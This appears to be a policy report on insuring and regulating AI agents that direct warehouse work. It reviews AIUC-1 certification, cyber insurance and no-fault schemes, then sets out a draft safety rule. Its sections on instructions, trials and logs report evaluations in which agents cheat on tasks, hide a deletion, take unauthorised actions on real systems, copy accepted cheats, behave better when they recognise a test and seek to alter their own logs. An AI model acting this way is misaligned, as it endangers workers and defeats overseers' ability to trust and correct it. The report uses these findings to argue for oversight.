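AIUC insures an agent only if it meets AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the standard's requirements and controls. The 15 July version has 51 active requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Several of these requirements would be useful in the warehouse.

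| Requirement | What the standard expects | Example in the warehouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised actions (B006) | Limits on which services the agent can reach, and alerts when it tries others | The agent can't open the truck scanners' settings |
| Tool calls (D003) | Approved functions only, checks on values before execution, caps and logs | The system refuses a target of 150 items an hour |
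| Outside tests of tool calls (D004) | Tests at least every three months | Testers try to get the agent past its limits |
| Accountability for changes (E004) | A named person approves changes such as a new model | Somebody signs off the March update |
| Logs (E015) | Records of inputs, processing steps and outputs | An inspector can reconstruct the decision of 12 March |

The standard separates what a company "should" do from what it "may" do. Human approval for sensitive actions and logs that nobody can secretly alter are both things a company "may" provide. The entire requirement to let users pause or stop the agent is optional, which would make little sense for an agent that directs trucks.

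No requirement in AIUC-1 deals specifically with injuries to workers. Its list of harmful outputs includes offensive content, bias, deception and angry replies, and the failure plans it requires concern harm to customers. But a company must also list the risks of its own system, and outside experts test the additional high risks on that list every three months. A vendor could add "raises the pace above the level in the risk assessment" to its list, and an insurer that wanted to use AIUC-1 for warehouses could insist that it do so.

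An assessment begins with deciding which agent to examine. An outside auditor accredited by AIUC then checks the company's controls. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says these checks cover production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests, which involve thousands of hostile prompts, and repeats them every quarter. It also reviews the results and issues the certificate. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and the company must be reassessed every year.

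AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor picks its auditor and decides which agent to submit. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that their company loses money if a certified agent causes a claim. The Hartford boiler company had the same incentive, but it sent its own inspectors, and boilers, unlike AI agents, did not change between visits.

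A vendor's certificate is also weak evidence of how well a warehouse has set up its own agent. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates do not prove that a particular use is properly configured. It advised reassessment after a change of model, permissions or instructions, which for many agents would mean every few weeks.

### Whether insurance has changed anyone's conduct

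As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of accidents or other failures between insured and uninsured agents. AIUC's condition presumably makes some vendors run tests they would otherwise skip. But the vendors who volunteer are probably careful ones, so a low failure rate among them would prove little about the effect of insurance. The closest evidence comes from cyber insurance, which has existed since the late 1990s.

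In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, in the hope that insurers would identify the best defences and reward firms that used them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this did not happen. Most insurers still set premiums by a firm's revenue and industry. They rely on questionnaires, and a firm can truthfully answer that it uses two-step logins while some old accounts lack them. A firm that improves its security therefore often pays the same as before.

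Insurers also learned little from their claims. A wave of ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020 caught them unprepared, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that the lawyers insurers send in after a breach sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use it. The insurer then can't find out which safeguards work. Brokers and customers also push for short, easy assessments, and an insurer that asks for more may lose the customer.

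The Institute for Law & AI published that second article and later a reply by Trout. Trout concedes that lawyers have obstructed learning, but he thinks cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of waiting for an annual form, and they agree on some controls that every customer must have. He argues that even a crude premium has some use because it rises with activity, which discourages a company from expanding a risky business too fast. He also points out that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor.

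Schwarcz and Wolff make the better case about the first twenty years of cyber insurance. Trout's examples show that insurers can demand more than they used to, but neither side compares breaches at similar firms with and without insurance.

The argument applies to some warehouse agents more than others. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may predict crashes of self-driving cars fairly well, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to count. Collisions with driverless trucks in a warehouse are similar. Schwarcz and Wolff are far more doubtful that insurers can predict the harm from agents that place unwanted orders or transfer money wrongly.

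No-fault compensation mostly removes the incentive to hide evidence, but subrogation could also bring it back. After a truck accident, the warehouse's compensation insurer wants the full log, while the vendor's liability insurer may prefer that nobody keeps one.

Both sides want governments to require more reporting of AI incidents. They disagree about liability, which Schwarcz and Wolff think has limited value for many AI risks. Comments published as the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) make the narrower point, which is hard to dispute, that insurance without liability probably won't make AI companies bear the costs they cause, because companies that aren't liable for harm have no liability to insure.

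### Extending no-fault compensation to AI

Several scholars want to borrow the idea behind workers' compensation and make the companies that build autonomous systems pay without proof of fault.

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed such a scheme for automated vehicles in 2019. Once about a quarter of registered vehicles were highly automated, their manufacturers would finance a fund that paid for all bodily injuries arising from the vehicles' operation. Injured people would not have to show a defect in the software, but in return they could not bring an ordinary lawsuit against the manufacturer. Abraham and Rabin reasoned that once nobody is driving, arguments about the driver's fault make little sense, and only the manufacturer can make the vehicle safer.

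That last step is weaker for an AI agent in a warehouse. A carmaker builds the whole car and controls its software, but the developer, the vendor and the warehouse each shape what an agent does. The warehouse can make a well-designed agent dangerous, for example by telling it to ship everything by six o'clock.

Herbert Zech, a German law professor, argued in 2021 that liability should fall on whoever can control the risk, and that social insurance might cover the harm when it is unclear who that is. His model resembles Germany's statutory accident insurance, and those who make and operate autonomous systems would pay into it. Victims would not have to search for the responsible company. However, the model could repeat the weakness of the German mutuals before 1914, when a firm that prevented an accident kept only a tiny share of the saving.

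Newer American proposals focus on disasters. Trout suggests no-fault liability for certain catastrophes and a mutual insurer, owned by AI developers, that would charge each developer according to its risk. He cites nuclear insurers as a precedent. Their estimate of one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation proved much more accurate than the one per 20,000 years in the latest government report at the time.

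CSIS calls for a layered backstop like the one for American nuclear plants. Private insurance would pay first, then an industry fund, and finally the federal government. CSIS cites a July 2026 report by AIUC and others that sketched about $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions for the second. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers pay investors to put up the money in advance by buying bonds. Investors would lose that money if a defined catastrophe occurred.

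| Proposal | Who pays | Who is covered | Who sets the safety rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abraham and Rabin | Vehicle manufacturers, through a fund | People injured by automated vehicles | Vehicle regulators, with manufacturers choosing further precautions |
| Zech | Makers and operators of autonomous systems | People harmed where responsibility is unclear | Existing regulators, unless the law gives the insurer prevention powers |
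| Trout | AI developers, through a mutual | Victims of defined catastrophes | The mutual, alongside government |
| CSIS | Private insurers, then the industry, then taxpayers | Those with claims from a certified catastrophe | Licensed verifiers, under goals set by government |
| AI Frontiers | Developers and bond investors | Developers facing catastrophic liability | Regulators, with investors pricing the risk |

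A Connecticut law signed in June 2026 lets the state license up to five of the verifiers that CSIS describes, starting in July 2027. They will check AI systems against goals that the state sets. Participation is voluntary, and companies that take part gain some help in court if someone sues them. The law does not create a compensation fund.

None of the proposals is designed for an injured picker, who already has no-fault cover from her employer's insurer. The useful change for her would be to move part of the bill to the vendor, which a sharing agreement could do without a new fund. If the vendor's insurer paid 30% of the cost of the two back injuries, it would owe $48,000. The same injuries in 500 of the vendor's 5,000 warehouses would bring that to $24 million, giving the vendor a strong reason to lower the agent's default pace. The vendor would also learn about injuries across its warehouses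 that no single warehouse could recognise as a pattern.

The vendor's insurer would have to agree, or the law would have to compel it. The insurer would reasonably refuse to pay for a picker who slipped on a wet floor if the agent had nothing to do with it, so the agreement would need to list injuries to which an agent could plausibly have contributed, such as strains among people working to its targets and collisions with trucks it dispatched. The two insurers would still have some disputes about causation, but only once, when they negotiated the list.

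## What a safety rule for workplace AI agents would require

Charging vendors for injuries gives them a reason to slow their agents down, but they pay after somebody is hurt, while a safety rule can require precautions beforehand. Existing law requires employers to assess risks and protect their staff, but each firm has to work out what that means for software that chooses its own steps.

### A draft rule

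The following draft is an illustration written for this report, and no insurer or inspectorate has issued it. It follows the style of an accident insurer's regulation, though an inspectorate could use most of it unchanged.

1. **Scope.** This rule applies when an AI agent sets people's tasks, pace or hours, or directs equipment that could injure someone, even if a person approves its decisions. It protects everyone who works on the site, including temporary staff and contractors.
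2. **Risk assessment.** Before the agent starts work, the employer must assess how its actions could harm people, singly and in combination, and must record the fastest pace of work it considers safe.
3. **Permissions.** The agent may have only the access its task requires. Systems that the agent cannot change must enforce limits on pace, hours and vehicle speed.
4. **Stop.** A supervisor on every shift must be able to stop the agent at once and switch to a prepared plan. The employer must practise this every three months.
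5. **Competent person.** The employer must appoint, in writing, someone who understands both the work and the agent, with the time and authority to restrict or stop it.
6. **Trial.** Before the agent acts unsupervised, it must complete a supervised trial with the other agents and software it will work with, in busy periods as well as quiet ones.
7. **Changes.** After any change to the model, instructions, permissions or connected tools, the employer must review the assessment and repeat the tests that the change affects. Until then, the agent must run on the old version or with reduced permissions.
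8. **Logs.** The employer must keep a record of the agent's actions, targets, versions and blocked requests for two years, where the agent cannot alter it.
9. **Reports.** The employer must tell its insurer about every injury to which the agent may have contributed, and every near miss that could have caused a serious injury. It may not penalise anyone for reporting.
10. **Workers' say.** The employer must consult workers or their representatives before the trial and at each review. Workers may refuse a dangerous instruction from the agent without losing pay.

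Most of the clauses adapt DGUV Regulation 1, the German insurers' basic regulation on prevention, as printed in the BGW's *DGUV Vorschrift 1 Grundsätze der Prävention* (2014). The BGW insures health and welfare services.

| Clause | Older rule it adapts | Place in the hierarchy of controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Regulation 1, § 1: covers people on site whom another insurer covers | None, since it only defines who is protected |
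| Risk assessment | § 3: assess hazards and document the result | Can remove the hazard altogether |
| Permissions | § 9: keep unauthorised people out of dangerous areas | Engineering |
| Stop | § 11: take defective equipment out of use; emergency stops on machines | Engineering, with an organisational fallback |
| Competent person | § 13: delegate safety duties in writing | Organisational |
| Trial | German law on work equipment: inspect some equipment before first use | Organisational |
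| Changes | § 3: review the assessment when conditions change | Organisational |
| Logs | Tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours | Organisational |
| Reports | § 16: workers report serious dangers and defects | Organisational |
| Workers' say | § 20: safety delegates; § 15: refuse plainly unsafe instructions | Organisational, with refusal near the bottom |

Permissions and the stop provide most of the protection, and the organisational clauses mainly help the firm check whether those two work. The risk assessment could achieve more than either if it led the warehouse to drop individual pick targets.

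Under § 13 of the older rules, a written appointment must define the person's responsibilities and powers, and the person must sign it. A shift planner who must ring head office before stopping the agent would lack the authority the draft requires. The scope clause matters for temporary pickers, whose own insurer may never visit the warehouse.

### Why instructions are not enough

The draft has no clause on what the employer should tell the agent. Firms will write instructions anyway, and good ones help, but evidence from 2026 shows that agents sometimes disobey them.

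Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one of the 25 scenarios, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

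A warehouse agent could take a similar shortcut. Suppose it has to ship every order by six o'clock and keep trucks out of any aisle with an open spill report. It could meet both requirements by closing a report while the spill is still on the floor. If it had 50 such opportunities a day, a cheating rate of 0.8% would mean one shortcut every two or three days, and a rate of 62.8% would mean about 31 a day. Real tasks may offer fewer opportunities than Gray Swan's scenarios, so these figures are not forecasts.

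The choice of model clearly matters, but a rule should not simply set a maximum score, because the scores are very uncertain and the ranking of models changes with the hazard. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the uncertainty range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a supplier's email.

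A model can recognise a prohibition and still violate it. The Decoder, a news site, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. The institute regards its counts of such behaviour as lower bounds because the software that checks the records may miss cases.

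Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The models also ran without the security safeguards of the released versions, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do this. They do show that a firm has to check the barrier itself and not rely on a statement in the instructions. For a warehouse, that means trying to reach the live truck controls from the agent's test account before the trial begins.

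In a separate test, the UK institute deliberately gave models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which reasoned their way around problems and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Developers may be able to fix the second cause with better training. An employer has to buy the model as trained, but it can restrict what the agent has access to.

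### What a trial can and cannot detect

It is unsafe to assume that an AI agent tested alone will behave the same way around other agents, though a forklift driver who passes a test alone will probably drive much the same way around colleagues. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

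Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the shared record cheated too. Warnings worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. If the system had already accepted the cheat, however, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

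These results come from programming tasks, and most of the detailed experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, the experiments strongly support testing a warehouse's agents together. If the dispatching agent closes a spill report and the warehouse system accepts it, the scheduling agent may learn from the shared record that it can meet the deadline by closing reports.

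Vaid's experiments also suggest that a firm that finds a shortcut should correct the check that accepted it, remove the example from the shared record and restart the agents. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

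A model may also behave better because it recognises a trial. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that added one line to the task, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's hardly changed. In earlier experiments by Anthropic, Claude also misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test. An employer should therefore not mention the trial in anything the agent reads, and should compare the agent's logs from the trial with those from the first month of normal work.

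Even an honest agent with a dangerous fault could pass a short trial. If it makes 50 decisions a day for two weeks, the supervisor sees 700. An agent that makes a dangerous choice once in a thousand decisions has about a 50% chance of making none in those 700 (0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50). A trial can catch common faults, but the limits in clause 3 have to stay in place afterwards to deal with rare ones.

Two weeks of supervision after every monthly update would take up nearly half the year, so the draft requires the firm to repeat only the tests that a change affects. Someone can check in an hour that a new model still cannot exceed the pick-rate limit. The firm would repeat the full trial when the agent gets new powers, or when its decisions after an update differ clearly from those before. It could also start each new version on one shift. The firm has to know about an update to do any of this, so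 a firm whose vendor changes models without notice could not comply with clause 7.

### How well people supervise automation

Decades of experiments suggest that people are bad at approving a system's decisions one by one, particularly when the system is usually right, even though having a person approve each decision would seem to be the simplest safeguard.

People may supervise an AI agent less attentively as it gets better. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people with several tasks caught about 82% of an automated system's failures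 when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when it stayed constant.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how human supervision of AI agents weakens. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. If they see a suggestion before forming their own view, they also tend to accept it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that such supervision can fail unnoticed long before anything visibly goes wrong.

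Requiring more approvals can make a system less safe, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026). Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes a day, of which ten are dangerous (the figures are invented). If the software sends the supervisor only the 40 it rates riskiest, including eight of the dangerous ones, and she catches 90% of those, about three dangerous changes get through. If it sends her all 200 and she catches only half of the dangerous ones because she is tired, five get through.

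The competent person in clause 5 should therefore review a few consequential decisions, such as a higher pace limit or a truck route through an occupied aisle, and otherwise watch for patterns and intervene. Experienced users already seem to work this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often.

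DGUV Forum recommends training, checklists and checks by a second person to counter excessive trust in AI. The evidence that a second person helps is weak. In a later cockpit experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, two-person crews made about as many errors from excessive trust as people working alone. A more promising idea comes from airport security, where software projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A warehouse could occasionally put a dangerous proposal that the system would never carry out into the approval queue and count how often the supervisor catches it.

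This research is also why the draft covers agents whose decisions a person approves. Otherwise a firm could avoid the rule by having a tired supervisor approve 200 decisions a day.

### Logs and near misses

Logs let people find failures that nobody noticed at the time, though they don't prevent accidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. No agent in the collection effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

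That may not remain true. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, found that agents looked for ways to alter their own records. The draft therefore requires the employer to keep the log where the agent cannot change it, much as a lorry's tachograph is sealed to deter the driver from altering its record.

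The two-year period is longer than the six months in the EU's AI Act. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, after missing it in a first search of about 141,000 records. A firm that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence. Two years is still too short for shoulder injuries that develop over a decade, so the employer should keep a yearly summary of targets for longer.

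Keeping the log for a long time also has a drawback for workers, because a detailed record of everyone's speed is a form of surveillance. The log needs to include each shift's target and the agent's commands, but it rarely needs workers' names, because if someone is injured, the old rota shows who was there.

Near misses provide evidence much earlier than injuries do. DGUV (2025) lists them among the sources for a risk assessment, but the law usually requires firms to report only actual accidents. In Germany, reportable accidents are mainly those that kill someone or keep them off work for more than three days, so a truck that stops just short of hitting a picker does not appear in the insurer's files.

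Aviation has the best-known system for collecting near misses. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. Pilots are also more willing to report because NASA has no power to punish them. An accident insurer can penalize an employer by raising its premium, so it should keep near-miss reports away from the staff who calculate premiums and promise that reporting won't raise them.

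Public reports of agents' mistakes suggest that minor cases would outnumber severe ones. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 unverified reports from users. It rates 40.7% as negligible and 3.4% as severe, or about twelve negligible incidents for every severe one. That ratio can't be used to predict workplace injuries, because people are more likely to post about dramatic failures and most of the reports concern software.

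Insurers could receive too many reports. If the pick-rate limit blocks 40 requests a month in each of 1,000 warehouses, reporting every one would produce 40,000 reports a month. The draft requires individual reports only for near misses that could have caused a serious injury. Firms could send the number of blocked requests once a quarter, and the insurer could look for sudden increases after a model update.

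### Work equipment, contractor or worker

The draft treats an agent as work equipment, the legal category for machines and tools. An agent could also plausibly be classed as a contractor, since it takes on jobs, or as a worker, since it follows instructions. Suppose the warehouse has told its agent never to send a truck into an aisle with an open spill report, and the agent sends one anyway. The truck's separate safety system stops it, and nobody is hurt.

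If the agent is equipment, its failure to follow the instruction is a defect. If workers cannot otherwise avoid the danger, § 11 of Regulation 1 requires the employer to take the agent out of use until the defect is fixed. This duty applies even if nobody knows why the agent ignored the instruction, and even if the employer gave the right one.

If the agent is treated as a contractor, it has broken the terms of its contract. Regulation 1 requires a client to help an outside firm assess hazards on the site and to make sure somebody supervises especially dangerous work. These duties make sense when a vendor runs the agent as a service. But the agent can't sign a contract, buy insurance or pay a fine. The warehouse would blame the vendor, the vendor would blame the warehouse's settings, and the trucks might keep running during the dispute.

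If the agent is something like a worker, it has been disobedient. An employer would normally respond with a warning, more training or dismissal. Vaid's experiments suggest that warnings do influence agents, so the comparison has some basis. But a warning to one version of an agent may have no effect on the next, and penalties have little effect on software, which has no wages to lose. Classing the agent as a worker would also encourage firms to treat accidents as its misconduct, repeating Heinrich's mistake of blaming the person nearest the machine.

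Equipment is the best category because it leaves the duty with the employer, who can act at once, but it has two weaknesses. First, legal definitions of work equipment refer to machines, tools and installations, so a firm could argue that they do not cover an agent that only writes rotas. A rule should therefore name agents expressly. Until then, Section 11 offers some help because it also requires employers to halt defective work procedures. Second, equipment normally has a defined purpose, while a general-purpose agent can be used for many different tasks, so the employer's risk assessment has to define what the agent may be used for.

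The draft still borrows from the rules for people. Section 7 forbids employers from giving a task to someone who plainly cannot do it safely, and the trial serves the same purpose for an agent.

### Three ways to issue the rule

An accident insurer could issue the draft as a binding regulation or make it a condition of insurance. A state body could publish it as guidance that gives a presumption of compliance, meaning that an employer who follows it is presumed to have met the law. An employer may use another method but must show that it is as good.

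| Form | Speed | Who has a say | What happens to a firm that ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding regulation | A year or more in Germany, often many years in the United States | Employers, workers and government in Germany | Orders and fines |
| Guidance with a presumption | Probably months to a few years | Usually employers, unions and government | It must prove that its own measures are adequate |
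| Insurance condition | The next renewal | Mainly the insurer, within state limits | It pays more or loses a discount |

A binding regulation has the most legitimacy in Germany, where workers' representatives vote on it and the ministry approves it, but issuing one is slow. Regulation 1 took effect almost 14 months after the ministry gave preliminary approval. American inspectors would wait much longer for a binding rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a safety standard.

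Guidance, such as Britain's approved codes of practice, is easier to change. If an employer is prosecuted and did not follow the relevant code, the court will find it at fault unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in another way. In Germany, the insurers' own rules carry no such presumption, but technical rules from the state's expert committees do. The committee on work equipment includes employers, unions, state authorities and accident insurers. It could write a technical rule on agents only if the law counts them as work equipment, which is another reason to settle whether they are.

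An insurance condition is the quickest kind of rule to introduce, and insurers could compare claims from firms that accept it with those from firms that don't. But workers have no vote on a private insurer's terms. A compensation insurer also has to pay injured workers whatever the employer did, so the condition would in practice be a premium discount for compliance.

It would probably be best to divide the draft into binding rules and guidance. The clauses on permissions, the stop, logs and reports should be binding, because they will change little and an inspector can check them in a day. The length of trials, the contents of logs and the tests after an update belong in guidance. Insurers could now offer a discount to firms that meet all ten clauses, which would show which clauses firms find unworkable before they become law.

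### Outdated rules, paperwork, small firms and overlap

Technology rules go out of date, and agents are changing especially fast. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's runs, while the newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. A rule based on either figure would soon be wrong. The draft names no model and sets no score, and its main limits are outside the model. If future agents almost never break instructions, those limits will rarely block anything and will be little burden. A limit can still block a good decision, for example when a new layout makes a faster pace comfortable, but the employer can then reassess the work and raise the limit. Regulation 1 also lets insurers exempt a firm that has equally effective measures and has submitted its workers' representatives' opinion.

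A more serious danger is that employers will comply only on paper. In the Norwegian trial of inspections, managers reported taking measures, but staff noticed no improvement in their working conditions. Employers could meet the draft's assessment, appointment and consultation clauses with three documents that nobody reads. An inspector should therefore begin with the controls she can test. She can request a pace above the limit, ask a supervisor on the night shift to stop the agent, and check the log for both events. If these tests fail, the employer should not be able to use a long risk assessment as a defence.

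What a small firm would need depends on what its agent does. A courier company with 12 staff that uses an agent to write rotas would need limits on hours, a way to stop the agent, a short assessment and someone in charge, usually the owner. Setting this up might take a day or two if the vendor supplied the limits and logs as standard, and far longer if it didn't. Insurers could provide a template assessment for each common use. DGUV already lets employers assess similar workplaces together and add only the differences, which would also help a chain with 40 warehouses. Exempting small firms would be a mistake, because a driver who has had five hours' sleep is as dangerous at a small company as at a large one.

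The draft rule overlaps with the AI Act on logs, human oversight and information for workers, though the AI Act's duties will not apply before December 2027. Employers should be able to use one log and one set of documents for both. Only the draft rule would limit the pace of work across the whole shift, require a rehearsed procedure for stopping the agent, and have employers report near misses to a body that also deals with the injuries. German insurers would have to confine their regulation to these additions anyway, because the ministry would probably reject one that repeated the AI Act.
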